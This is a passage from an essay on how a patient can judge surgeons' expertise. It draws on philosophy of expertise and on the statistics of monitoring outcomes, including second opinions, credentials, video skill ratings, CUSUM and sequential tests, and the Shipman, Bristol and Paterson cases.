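It also matters how common the need for surgery is. The table gives the chance that an operation is right when every surgeon consulted recommends it.

| Opinions the patient has | Half of such knees need surgery | One in five needs surgery |
|---|---|---|
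| One surgeon | 80% | 50% |
| Two, independent | 94% | 80% |
| Two, second copies half the time | 86% | 60% |
| Two, second always copies | 80% | 50% |

A second opinion of this kind does not by itself make the patient's choices more accurate. When both answers are equally likely, two independent surgeons disagree 32 per cent of the time. If she picks between them at random when they disagree, she is right 80 per cent of the time overall, the same as with one surgeon. To do better, she has to settle disagreements another way. If she asks a third independent surgeon to break the tie, she is right about 90 per cent of the time, and she needs the third surgeon in only about a third of cases. A second opinion also helps if she wants to be, say, 90 per cent sure before letting anyone operate, since two independent recommendations to operate would make her that sure and one would not.

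Surgeons can make the same mistake without copying each other, because they may have read the same blurred scan or learned from the same textbook. Suppose that something misleads every surgeon in one case in ten, that they otherwise err independently, and that each is right 80 per cent of the time overall. When two surgeons agree, they are right about 86 per cent of the time, but when ten all agree, they are right only about 73 per cent of the time. Ten people erring independently would usually include a dissenter, so unanimity makes it more likely that something has misled them all. The majority view of the ten would be right nearly 90 per cent of the time across all cases. Copies of a single AI system may share far more of their errors than surgeons do.

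For the same reason, a patient should not just count how many surgeons hold each view. If five surgeons repeat what one teacher told them, they count as one opinion. If two independent surgeons disagree with them, and the teacher and these two are each right 80 per cent of the time, the two are right in 80 per cent of such disputes. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a layperson could assume experts were independent until she had evidence against it. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often share a common influence, and that laypeople can know this.

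Levy objects that it takes an expert to judge whether experts are independent enough. Scientists rely on each other constantly, and usually rightly, and how much they should do so varies even between subfields. That is a serious difficulty for someone assessing a whole science, but less of one for the knee patient, who can create some of the independence herself. Goldman says that a second expert adds evidence either by reaching the conclusion separately or by examining the first expert's reasons critically and finding no flaw. The patient can get a separate conclusion by not telling the second surgeon what the first advised, and by having a new scan if the old one was poor.

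### Credentials and years in practice

On Goldman's account, credentials are also a form of agreement between experts. A medical board certifies a surgeon when it is satisfied that she has mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental. A certificate therefore rules out most impostors, but it does little to help a patient choose between two certified surgeons. Levy says that both sides in public disputes usually have excellent credentials. For example, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, became an ally of the campaigners whom historians call "merchants of doubt".

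Credentials can also be out of date. Grundmann notes that certificates and awards mainly reflect past expertise, and gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS. For *Systematic Review*, Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) searched for studies published from 1966 to June 2004 that related doctors' knowledge or quality of care to their age or years in practice. They found 62 studies, reported in 59 papers. More than half suggested that performance declines with time in practice, according to Ling (2005) in *Does Practice Make Perfect?*. Choudhry told the Harvard Gazette (2005) that the results were paradoxical because people generally assume that experience improves care.

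The finding is a good reason not to treat age as a sign of quality, but it doesn't show that a given doctor gets worse with age. Comparing older and younger doctors can't separate the effects of ageing from those of training under older standards. The share of studies that found a decline also doesn't measure how large the decline was. And some of what a doctor gains with age is hard to measure. American Medical News (2005) reported that the review acknowledged that humanism and judgement might improve. In the same article, Fletcher said that patients like an older doctor's experience and confidence, but that these do not replace knowing the evidence.

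The decline is a reason for certificates to expire unless the doctor passes a new assessment, which some countries call revalidation. The assessment can show that a doctor still knows the current standards. It is harder to learn whether revalidation improves care, because doctors who choose to recertify may have been more conscientious to begin with.

### Letting other surgeons watch

Colleagues who watch a surgeon operate can see much more than a board that reads her application. In Michigan, 20 bariatric surgeons (who operate on the stomach and gut to help people lose weight) each submitted a video of themselves performing a gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons rated each video from 1 to 5 without knowing who was operating. The average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. Researchers then compared the ratings with results for 10,343 patients in a clinical registry. *Videotape review reveals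 flaws in tech credentialing* gives the results for the five highest-rated and five lowest-rated surgeons.

| Outcome | Five highest-rated surgeons | Five lowest-rated surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Complications | 5.2% | 14.5% |
| Deaths | 0.05% | 0.26% |
| Further operations | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Readmissions | 2.7% | 6.3% |
| Length of operation | 98 minutes | 137 minutes |

These differences are large, and they are based on a signal that no patient could have interpreted herself. If what the ratings measured caused these differences, a patient who switched from a surgeon in the lowest-rated group to one in the highest would cut her risk of a complication by almost two-thirds. But the study included only 20 surgeons, and the highest-rated ones may have worked in better hospitals or with better teams.

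Later studies found limits to what the ratings predict. *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* reports that, a year after a bypass, patients of the highest-rated surgeons had lost 67.2 per cent of their excess weight and patients of the lowest-rated had lost 68.5 per cent. Sleep apnoea and high blood pressure improved about equally often in both groups. Diabetes resolved in more of the lowest-rated surgeons' patients (78.8 per cent against 72.8 per cent), though lower surgical skill probably did not cause the difference. A patient's weight and blood sugar over a year may depend much more on the patient and the follow-up care than on the surgeon's technical skill.

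Skill at one operation also didn't predict results in another. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* compared surgeons' skill ratings for bypass with their complication rates for sleeve gastrectomy, in which the surgeon removes part of the stomach. The rates were 5.7 per cent for the highest-rated quarter, 6.4 per cent for the middle half and 5.5 per cent for the lowest quarter. Ratings based on videos of the sleeve operation itself predicted results only slightly better. *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* found no significant effect on complications overall, though the top-rated surgeons had fewer obstructions, haemorrhages and repeat operations. Severe complications were very rare for every surgeon, so any effect of skill on them would have been hard to detect. A patient asking around about a surgeon should therefore ask about the operation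 she is going to have.

Surgeons could easily game such ratings. The University Record's *Study examines surgical skill and weight loss surgery success* notes that participation was voluntary and that each surgeon chose the single video to submit. They had little reason to cheat when nothing depended on the result, but if referrals depended on it, they would presumably submit their best operation of the year. A hospital could prevent this by recording every operation and choosing the videos itself, but the videos still wouldn't show whether the patients needed the operations.

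A patient can more easily find out how many operations a surgeon performs. The top-rated surgeons in the sleeve study did about 224 sleeve operations a year each, and the bottom-rated did about 73. Practice may have made the busy surgeons better, or other doctors may have sent more patients to surgeons they knew to be good. Either way, volume is some evidence of competence. It is worse evidence about motive, because a surgeon can also become busy by recommending surgery to people who don't need it.

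### Interests and biases

A patient who knows nothing about knee surgery can still ask who profits from it. On Goldman's account, if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about a second, and no other basis for preferring either, he should trust the second more.

Goldman's medical example is a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues examined published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by non-profit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. The companies might have biased the analysis, or might have paid mainly for studies of drugs they already expected to do well. A reader can't tell which from these figures, but in either case a favourable report funded by a company is weak evidence. An unfavourable one is more striking because it goes against the company's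 interest.

Experts with something to hide can make their interests harder to see. Levy describes how the tobacco industry funded research into real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking, partly to cultivate friendly experts. Experts with something to hide can also accuse their opponents of bias. Climate scientists, for example, do depend on grants and care about prestige. Levy thinks a novice who is seriously unsure whom to trust will struggle to judge whether those pressures distort their work as badly as industry money does.

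Goldman is more worried about a bias that affects a whole field, because it also makes second opinions from that field less reliable. If every surgeon in a region earns a fee per operation, the patient would do better to ask a physiotherapist or a salaried doctor as well. The physiotherapist may favour physiotherapy, but at least doesn't share the surgeons' bias towards operating.

### Claims that become checkable

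Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the layperson's best evidence, but it is unclear how a layperson who can't tell whether the expert's present answer is right could tell whether the past ones were.

His solution is that laypeople can eventually check many claims that they can't check at first. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day can look up and see. A novice who sees someone repeatedly get such claims right can conclude that this person knows something others don't, without learning how the predictions work. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines. Once the novice has verified a few experts this way, she has some reason to trust the people they train and recommend, which is part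 of why credentials are valuable.

The method works less well for medical treatment than for eclipses. Goldman says a novice can watch a treatment being applied and see the patient recover "faster than untreated systems do". The knee patient can see that she has recovered, but not how she would have done without treatment. Levy makes the same point about cars. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work. This is evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but poor evidence that the old ones needed replacing.

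A patient can still get more out of this source than she usually does by asking the surgeon, before the operation, how many weeks it will be until she can climb stairs and how likely a second operation is. If a surgeon tells patient after patient "six weeks" and most of them take twelve, anyone who collects the answers has reason to doubt the rest of the surgeon's advice. One patient's result would prove almost nothing, and even hundreds may be too few if the outcome is death, which is rare after most operations. Grundmann adds that many scientific predictions can be checked only in laboratories, and that some fields make few predictions.

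Goldman also hopes that experts can judge each other's records and pass their verdicts on to laypeople as reputation. In *Track Records*, Huang describes a computer simulation in which this fails even though everyone can see everyone else's record perfectly. Simulated scientists try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin, updates her beliefs, and predicts the next toss. Some update more accurately than others. A scientist's record is the average accuracy of her predictions so far. In one version, the scientists rank each other by record but form their beliefs alone. In another, each also moves her beliefs towards those of the scientists with the best records.

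Across 600 runs of 100 rounds each, listening to the top performers made the group less accurate on average and greatly weakened the link between being sought after and being right. Early records are mostly luck, so lucky scientists attract followers, their mistakes spread, and soon everyone believes roughly the same thing. After that, no one can use the records to tell good scientists from bad ones, because people with nearly identical beliefs make nearly identical predictions.

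When Huang made the scientists wait until the 51st toss to listen to anyone, accuracy improved greatly. Having half of them choose their informants at random helped only modestly. In a similar model by Bruner and Holman, the scientists learn more slowly whom to consult, and reliable people do end up as the main sources. The danger therefore seems to come from using records before they are long enough, rather than from using them at all. If something similar happens among doctors, a surgeon with a lucky first year could gain referrals, and then a reputation, from colleagues who are mostly copying each other. Patients who ask a doctor to recommend a surgeon should also ask what the recommendation is based on.

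### Should laypeople give up?

Levy concludes that philosophers should stop trying to solve the novice/expert problem. His argument relies on epistemic trespassing, in which an expert passes judgement on a question in someone else's field. A virologist who announces that lockdowns do more harm than good is trespassing, and her judgement is unreliable even though she is a trained scientist. Levy argues that a novice who applies Goldman's tests to a live dispute does much the same with less training. The novice has to judge whether the experts are independent enough, or whose funding is more corrupting, and answering these questions also takes expertise.

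Levy accepts that people use the tests, and that this filters out some bad advice. But he thinks they use them only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust the people those universities hire, while someone who trusts other institutions will reason the same way and believe different people. Neither can use the tests to show that they were right to trust those institutions in the first place. Levy would rather change people's surroundings so that reliable sources reach more of them and genuine experts are easier to see than charlatans.

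Grundmann is more hopeful, though he isn't replying to Levy. He agrees that most of the tests are weak, and that agreement among experts doesn't help someone who can't yet tell who the experts are. But he thinks a layperson can get around this problem by first identifying members of the scientific community. When that community works properly, it admits trained people, rewards criticism and stays open to different views, so its members are probably at least minimally expert. The layperson can then follow their consensus unless she learns, perhaps from journalists, that the science has gone wrong, as it did under Lysenko in the Soviet Union.

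As Levy could point out, this too begins with trust in an institution. Someone who thinks climate science is corrupt will not be persuaded by hearing that climate scientists agree. But the knee patient is seldom in that position. She and both her surgeons probably trust the same medical schools and journals, and nobody has spent millions to make the mistaken surgeon look credible. She may only need to extend trust she already has. If there is a medical consensus about when this operation helps, she can ask whether her case fits it.

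Levy also says of track records that if the test were useful, "we'd already have used it by now". This may be true of a public quarrel that has gone on for decades, but not of evidence that nobody has collected yet. Before anyone rated the Michigan videos, no patient could have known which surgeons' operations led to nearly three times as many complications. Levy's examples of what has worked elsewhere include trade associations and stock exchanges, which developed when buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller. A hospital that published blinded ratings of its surgeons would give patients a similar substitute for knowing the surgeon.

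### Whether patients' trust follows quality

Patients already use indirect signs to decide which doctors to trust, some better than others. Shaya, Al Homsi and colleagues (2019), in *Factors associated with the public's trust in physicians*, interviewed 27 people in Lebanon. Many had more trust in doctors who had trained in Western Europe or North America, or who worked in reputable private hospitals. All of them had more trust in doctors recommended by a relative. Some trusted doctors more for having appeared in the media, and one said, "Everyone who goes on the television is good." Most also cared about professional dress.

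Other answers were shrewder. Most participants wanted a doctor who was up to date as well as experienced, and one said that an experienced doctor who had not kept up would be worse than a new graduate, which is broadly in line with the review by Choudhry and colleagues. Another wanted the government to reassess doctors' competence periodically. Participants also said they judged competence by whether the diagnosis was right and the treatment worked, which is sensible when a patient can find out. The study had 27 participants, chosen partly for convenience, so it shows what kinds of reasons people give but not how common each one is.

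*A model of contributors to a trusting patient-physician relationship* (Lerch, Hänggi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 45 studies of what makes patients trust their doctors. The factors include competence, communication, caring, and time spent together. Patients can judge whether a doctor listens and explains things, so their high ratings are reasonable evidence that the doctor does, but weaker evidence of technical quality. A surgeon with a kind manner may get high ratings from patients who never needed the operation, and from patients who would have had fewer complications with another surgeon.

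Trust may itself be good for patients. Lerch and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which patients with more trust had better health outcomes, as well as studies linking trust to following treatment more closely. But recovery may also lead patients to trust their doctors more. In some of the studies they reviewed, patients trusted their doctors less after a cancer relapse or when their condition failed to improve, though other studies found no such link.

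If recovering makes patients trust their surgeon more, that alone could produce an impressive correlation between trust and recovery. Suppose half of a knee surgeon's patients recover whatever they think of her, and that afterwards 80 per cent of those who recovered trust her, compared with 50 per cent of those who did not. A survey would find that 62 per cent of the trusting patients had recovered, against 29 per cent of the rest, although trust had no effect on recovery. Self-reported outcomes add another problem, because the same person supplies both answers. A cheerful patient may rate both her surgeon and her knee highly, and a patient who likes her surgeon may describe the same pain as milder. A more convincing study would randomly assign some patients to something that raises trust without changing the treatment, such as longer conversations, and then measure something the patient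 does not report, such as how far the knee bends.

Trust could plausibly help patients. Shaya and colleagues suggest that patients who trust a doctor stay with that doctor, who then knows their history and can spot risks more accurately. But following advice closely helps only if the advice is good. The people they interviewed said they would stay loyal to a trusted doctor despite occasional mistakes, and would seek a second opinion when they did not trust one. If patients behave this way, those who wrongly trust their surgeon are the least likely to have a bad recommendation checked.

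## Reading outcome records when bad results are rare

If patients who trust a surgeon seldom check the surgeon's advice, someone else has to track how those patients do. Death is the obvious outcome to count because it matters so much and is indisputable. But few patients die after most operations, so a dangerous surgeon's record can easily look good for a year or even several.

### A poor surgeon with an ordinary record

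Suppose 3 per cent of patients normally die after some operation, a poor surgeon loses 6 per cent, and every surgeon does 100 of these operations a year. A regulator flags any surgeon with seven or more deaths in a year. About 3 per cent of normal surgeons will have that many through bad luck alone. The regulator will flag only about 39 per cent of poor surgeons, because they average six deaths and so usually have fewer than seven.

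Now suppose 20 of 1,000 surgeons are poor. The regulator flags about 38 surgeons, of whom roughly 8 are poor and the rest were unlucky. It misses the other 12 poor surgeons. A patient who avoids every flagged surgeon cuts her chance of getting a poor one from 2 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, which should reassure her only a little.

The regulator can move the threshold, but this reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

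| Deaths that trigger a flag | Normal surgeons flagged (of 980) | Poor surgeons flagged (of 20) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 179 | 14 | 7% |
| 7 or more | 31 | 8 | 20% |
| 9 or more | 3 | 3 | 48% |

The best threshold depends on what happens after a surgeon is flagged. If a colleague privately reviews some case notes, a threshold of five deaths may be sensible. If a newspaper prints the surgeon's name, even nine is too low, because about half of the surgeons named would be normal.

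The example assumes that all surgeons have equally ill patients, but the best surgeons may get the sickest ones. Analysts allow for this through risk adjustment. They use the records of earlier patients to estimate each patient's chance of dying, then add up these chances to get the expected number of deaths. A surgeon who operates on 50 patients with a 2 per cent risk and 50 with an 8 per cent risk should expect five deaths. If six die, her raw death rate is twice the usual 3 per cent, but the number of deaths is only 20 per cent above expectation.

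Analysts can adjust outcomes only for recorded risk factors. In *Should interventions to reduce variation in care quality target doctors or hospitals?*, Gutacker, Bloor and colleagues (2018) studied about a million patients in English hospitals and adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses, earlier emergency admissions and local poverty. These factors explained between 17 and 27 per cent of the variation in deaths, depending on the condition, and only 3 to 4 per cent of the variation in emergency readmissions. Much of the rest is chance, but some is probably unrecorded frailty. A surgeon whose patients are frailer than recorded will look worse than she is, and collecting more cases will make the regulator more confident in that wrong result without correcting it.

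Adjustment can also overcorrect. If a hospital records a complication of surgery as an illness that the patient arrived with, the patient's predicted risk of death will be too high, and a death from that complication will seem less surprising than it should.

### What national records could detect

The National Health Service (NHS) in England began publishing death rates for individual surgeons in June 2013. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013) describes a study in the *Lancet* by Kate Walker and colleagues, who asked whether surgeons did enough operations for the figures to be useful. They calculated statistical power, which here is the chance that a test will detect a surgeon who really does perform poorly. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Low statistical power leads to false reassurance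 when examining surgical outcomes*, they defined poor performance as twice the national death rate and used the conventional 5 per cent significance level.

Heart surgeons did about 100 operations a year, but a typical bowel cancer surgeon did only about ten. The typical bowel cancer surgeon would have had to do ten times as many for one year's figures to reveal even 60 per cent of the poor ones. Over three years, about three-quarters of heart surgeons and hip fracture surgeons did enough operations to reach that rate, compared with 17 per cent of bowel cancer surgeons and 9 per cent of surgeons who removed the stomach or oesophagus.

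Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, calculated the statistical power of the figures published for six procedures in the UK. The table gives their results for five. The caseloads are means or medians over periods of up to several years.

| Operation | Patients who die | Operations per surgeon | Surgeons the figures would detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach or oesophageal cancer | 4.5% | 23 | Under 20% of those with three times the usual death rate |
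| Colon cancer | 3.0% | 55 | About 20% of those with three times the usual rate |
| Hip replacement | 0.4% | 48 | Under 20% of those with five times the usual rate |
| Thyroid removal | 0.08% | 69 | Under 20% of those with five times the usual rate |
| Weight-loss surgery | 0.07% | 75 | Under 20% of those with five times the usual rate |

A colon surgeon with three times the usual death rate would need to do more than 200 operations before there was a 90 per cent chance of detecting the problem from the figures. Thyroid and weight-loss surgeons are unlikely to do enough operations in a career. A weight-loss surgeon with five times the usual death rate has about a 77 per cent chance of doing 75 operations without a death.

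The published figures covered more than 3,000 surgeons, and all but one had acceptable results. That would be good news if we could identify most dangerous surgeons from such figures.

Few surgeons in Illinois stood out from the rest even when complications were counted as well as deaths. Quinn, Bilimoria and colleagues (2018), in *Creating Individual Surgeon Performance Assessments*, analysed 123,141 operations by 2,724 surgeons at 51 hospitals over 30 months. They looked at seven outcomes, with overall rates from 0.62 to 7.14 per cent. No surgeon stood out on three of them, and between 1 and 11 surgeons did on each of the other four.

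Reliability is the share of the variation between surgeons' figures that reflects real differences rather than luck. In the study, the median reliability was below 0.1 for every outcome, so luck accounted for more than nine-tenths of the variation for a typical surgeon.

Reliability depends on the number of patients, n, and on v, the share of the variation between individual patients' results that comes from the doctor. The standard formula is

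R = nv / (1 + (n − 1)v).

If v is 2 per cent, 50 patients give a reliability of about 0.5. It takes about 115 patients to reach 0.7, which Gutacker and colleagues cite as a common standard for confidential feedback, and about 440 to reach the 0.9 suggested for public reporting or deciding pay.

The median surgeon in Illinois had only 17 operations on record, which makes the results less reliable. Reliability is also lower because the surgeons' results seemed to differ little once luck was removed. If surgeons are that similar, a patient loses little by being unable to tell them apart. But surgeons may differ more than that, because in the Michigan video study, complications were nearly three times as common among patients of the lowest-rated surgeons. The Michigan researchers could detect a difference more easily because they used the ratings to sort surgeons into groups and then pooled thousands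 of patients.

### Commoner outcomes, longer records and larger units

Harrison and colleagues recommend counting outcomes that are more common than death, such as complications, readmissions or poor recovery of function. Suppose 15 per cent of a normal surgeon's patients have a complication, against 30 per cent of a poor surgeon's. Flagging surgeons who have 22 or more complications in 100 operations would wrongly flag about 4 per cent of normal surgeons and catch about 97 per cent of poor ones, whereas counting deaths caught 39 per cent.

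It is hard to find a common outcome that matters to patients and depends mainly on the surgeon. Gutacker and colleagues could measure doctors' effects on length of stay much more reliably than their effects on deaths, but a patient may stay longer because nobody has arranged care at home. Harrison and colleagues point out that patient satisfaction depends on the whole hospital. Recording a complication also leaves doctors more room for judgement than recording a death does.

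Another remedy is to pool several years of results. With 300 operations instead of 100, flagging surgeons with 15 or more deaths would wrongly flag about 4 per cent of normal surgeons and catch about 80 per cent of poor ones. But by then poor surgeons would have caused an average of nine extra deaths each. A surgeon may also have improved or declined over the three years, so the pooled rate may not reflect their current performance.

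Hospitals could instead require each surgeon to perform a minimum number of operations. This would give each surgeon a longer record, and patients may do better with surgeons who operate often. Harrison and colleagues mention three American hospital systems that tried to introduce such minimums, but the minimum for hip replacement was 25 operations a year, far too few to make a death rate informative.

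Walker and colleagues recommended reporting results for the team or hospital when individual surgeons do too few operations. Gutacker and colleagues found that reliability was above 0.85 for the median hospital on every measure, but also that doctors accounted for more of the variation than hospitals in nearly every comparison. Readers can therefore miss a bad doctor even when the hospital's figure is reliable. Suppose a hospital has ten surgeons who each do 100 operations a year, and one of them is poor. The expected number of deaths rises from 30 to 33, but luck alone moves the total by five or more in about two years out of five.

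### What a clean record rules out

Some experts have no failures on record at all. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

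A surgeon who has done 40 operations without a death could therefore have a true death rate as high as 7.5 per cent, which is higher than the poor surgeon's. After 75 weight-loss operations without a death, the bound is 4 per cent, more than 50 times the national rate. The bound would fall to the national rate only after about 4,300 operations without a death, and an exactly average surgeon would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing that many without one.

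The rule also shows how many checked recommendations a client needs when bad advice could do great damage. In the earlier threshold example, with an extra damage of 50, the client could tolerate about a 0.6 per cent chance of unfaithful advice. To support a bound that low, she would need about 500 recommendations in a row with no unfaithful advice, each checked by someone who could recognise it. If one were unfaithful, the bound would become about 4.7/n and she would need roughly 800 in total.

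All of this assumes that the expert's future cases will be like the past ones, which is a poor assumption about someone who can choose when to do harm. Harold Shipman, an English GP, murdered patients over more than two decades. *Patient-centred care after Shipman* (Baker, 2004) reports that he killed three people between 1990 and 1993, at least 30 in 1996 and at least 37 in 1997. The lower number of killings from 1990 to 1993 gave no warning of the later increase.

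### Counting deaths as they happen

Noticing a change like that requires repeated checks, and each one is another chance for a false alarm. Under the rule of seven deaths, a normal surgeon has about a 3 per cent chance of being flagged in one year and about a 27 per cent chance of being flagged at least once in ten years.

The sequential probability ratio test deals with this by keeping a running score. After each operation, the analyst divides how likely the result would be with a poor surgeon by how likely it would be with a normal one, and multiplies the score by that ratio. In the 3 and 6 per cent example, each death doubles the score and each survival multiplies it by 94/97, or about 0.97, so it takes about 22 survivals to cancel one death.

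The score starts at 1. If it reaches 19, the analyst raises the alarm, and if it falls to 1/19, the analyst concludes that the surgeon is normal. These limits keep each kind of error to about 5 per cent. Five deaths in the first 21 operations would trigger the alarm. With a poor surgeon, the analyst needs about 220 operations on average to reach a conclusion, whereas a test with a fixed number of operations would need about 500 for the same error rates.

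If the analyst keeps scoring past the lower limit, earlier good results can hide a later decline. After 500 operations at the normal death rate, a surgeon who became poor would typically do another 400 before the score returned to its starting point. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart prevents this by plotting the logarithm of the score and keeping it from falling below zero. But the analyst can't use a CUSUM to clear a surgeon either, and even a normal surgeon will eventually cross any threshold if monitoring goes on long enough. In a risk-adjusted version, the death of a very ill patient adds less to the total than the death of a healthy one.

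Harrison and colleagues favour continuous monitoring of this kind, and accept that it means more reviews of surgeons who have done nothing wrong.

### When an alarm would have sounded for Shipman

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied the test to deaths among Shipman's patients aged 65 and over between 1979 and 1997. The test would have raised an alarm in either 1985 or 1997, depending on which data and comparison doctors they used.

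Most of his victims died between those two dates. In *Shipman's statistical legacy*, Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) describe an 81-year-old woman whom Shipman killed in January 1986, just after the earlier alarm would have sounded at the end of 1985. She was the 65th of his 260 confirmed or probable victims. That alarm might have saved nearly 200 people, but more than 60 would already have been dead. In practice no one could have run the test, because nobody had data on individual GPs' death rates.

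The public inquiry into the murders asked researchers at Imperial College London whether routine monitoring would work. They made CUSUM charts for 1,009 GPs, including Shipman, with data from 1993 to 1999. Death rates adjusted for patients' ages still varied more than 30-fold between GPs, so a murderer's rate would not necessarily stand out. In the early 1990s Shipman had about ten more deaths a year than expected. That put him only about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, according to Plus Magazine's *Could maths have caught Shipman*.

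The number of innocent doctors flagged depended on the size of the increase that the charts were designed to detect. *Following Shipman* (2003) reports that charts set to detect an increase of two standard deviations flagged Shipman and 32 other GPs. Charts set to detect four standard deviations flagged Shipman and 11 others. England and Wales had at least 27,000 GPs, so at the same rates a national system would have flagged about 860 innocent doctors with the first setting, or about 300 with the second.

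Somebody then has to investigate them. Five of the 11 worked in West Sussex, and Billett, Kendall and Old (2005) examined their cases in *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates*. After adjustment for age and sex, these doctors' patients had died at between 1.45 and 2.39 times the local rate. Two experienced GPs read the notes of 153 patients who had died and found no evidence of poor care. The doctors with the highest death rates also had the largest share of deaths in nursing homes, and Billett and colleagues concluded that their rates were most likely high because they had many nursing-home residents as patients.

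This explanation is plausible, but the investigation could not confirm it or rule it out. The reviewers knew which doctors they were investigating and had no similar records from other doctors to compare. In 39 cases neither reviewer would have signed the death certificate on the evidence in the notes, apparently because the notes were so thin. Billett and colleagues point out that care in nursing homes can itself be poor, so having many patients there doesn't fully excuse a high death rate. Even this review, which covered only one year for each doctor, was slow and expensive.

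Spiegelhalter and Best still thought monitoring GP practices was feasible if the data were good enough. They wanted to use alarms as a screening tool, followed by a cautious investigation in several stages. That seems right for detecting poor care, but it is weak protection against murder, since even the early alarm would have come after dozens of deaths. Someone who examines each unexpected death has a chance to notice the first few murders. After Shipman, England introduced medical examiners. *Qualitative exploration of the Medical Examiner role in identifying problems* describes them as independent senior doctors who scrutinise deaths that no coroner investigates.

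### Warnings that nobody acted on

An alarm is useful only if somebody responds to it. In March 1998 the police looked into concerns about how many of Shipman's patients were dying, but they closed the investigation without finding the murders, and he went on killing until June. The Shipman Inquiry later devoted a report to this failure.

Too many babies died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that a sequential test could have detected the problem once the 1991 national register of heart surgery came out, because the hospital's results could then be compared with national figures. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist at the hospital, began raising concerns in 1990 and later collected his own figures. The surgery continued until 1995. A public inquiry under Ian Kennedy reported in 2001 that between 30 and 35 more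 babies had died from 1991 to 1995 than would have been expected at a typical unit.

The inquiry found plenty of data in Bristol but confusion about who was responsible for acting on it. One of the surgeons was also the hospital's medical director for part of this time, so a colleague who doubted his results might have had to raise those doubts with him.

Death rates would probably never have exposed Ian Paterson, a breast surgeon who worked in NHS and private hospitals in the West Midlands. He operated on people who did not need surgery, and in some mastectomies he left breast tissue behind, which increased the risk that cancer would return. Few patients die within a month of such operations, and some of his had never had cancer, so his results may have looked excellent. Colleagues raised concerns from 2003, but his NHS employer did not suspend him until 2011. In 2017 a court convicted him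 of wounding patients, and an inquiry led by Graham James reported in 2020.

### Who holds the records and who can stop the work

Whoever holds the records needs to see all of an expert's work. Paterson's NHS employer and the private hospitals could each directly see only part of his practice, and the 2020 inquiry recommended a single national record of each consultant's whole practice. The record holder also needs comparable figures from elsewhere, which Bristol lacked before the national register. It should not earn money from the expert's work, because that gives it a reason to accept a comforting explanation.

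England has had part of such a system since 2007. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, researchers at Imperial College send hospitals monthly alerts when CUSUM charts show high death rates for any of 122 diagnoses and procedures. An early alert helped start the investigation into Stafford Hospital, which uncovered severe failings in emergency care. The alerts are about hospitals, though, so they would be a poor way to find one bad surgeon among ten. It is also unclear how often hospitals respond usefully to such monitoring. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* reports no known published work on how hospitals respond to the commercial tools that many health systems use.

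The power to suspend should belong to a named person who does not report to the expert. Normally this would be someone senior at the hospital, who can stop the work the same day. But if the hospital does nothing within a fixed time, the decision should pass to a regulator, because the hospital may be protecting its income or reputation. In Bristol, neither the surgeon who was medical director nor a worried anaesthetist was well placed to decide.

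Suspending a flagged surgeon during an investigation is worthwhile if pL is greater than (1 − p)C, where p is the chance that the surgeon is poor, L is the harm avoided by stopping a poor surgeon, and C is the harm done by stopping a normal one. If 8 of 38 flags are correct, p is about 0.2, so L would have to be about four times C.

Suppose an investigation takes three months, and each surgeon would normally do 25 operations in that time. Suspending all 38 flagged surgeons would prevent about six deaths among the patients of the 8 poor ones. It would also delay about 950 operations or move them to other surgeons. If this raised those patients' average risk of dying by more than about 0.6 percentage points, the suspensions would cause more deaths than they prevented. Delaying an operation on a sore knee would probably do little harm, but delaying an urgent heart operation that nobody else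 nearby can do could easily be more dangerous than letting the flagged surgeon operate.

A quick review before suspension makes the choice easier. If reviewers who read the case notes recognise 80 per cent of the poor surgeons and wrongly suspect 10 per cent of the normal ones, about nine surgeons will remain under suspicion, and six of them will be poor. The reviewers should also consider whether the surgeon is at fault. *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons* recommends control charts partly because they help to separate a system's ordinary variation from variation with a special cause. If every surgeon in a unit has poor results, the cause may be something they share, such as the intensive care ward, and suspending one surgeon will not fix it.

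The 2020 inquiry recommended that hospitals suspend a professional under investigation whenever they perceive any risk to patient safety. That would have been the right response to someone like Paterson, whose colleagues had described specific harm. But if hospitals suspended every surgeon with a statistical flag, they would suspend about four normal surgeons for each poor one. A death rate above the threshold should therefore lead to a review within days. If someone who saw the work credibly reports specific harm, the hospital should stop that work immediately, even if the surgeon's death rate is normal. Hospitals should write these rules down before they have a particular surgeon in mind, since it is easy to find excuses for a colleague.

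They also need a rule for letting the surgeon return. Supervised operating can reveal gross incompetence, but 30 operations without a death would rule out only a death rate above about 10 per cent, so the decision to reinstate would have to depend mostly on what the supervisor saw.

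## Checking a sample of the work

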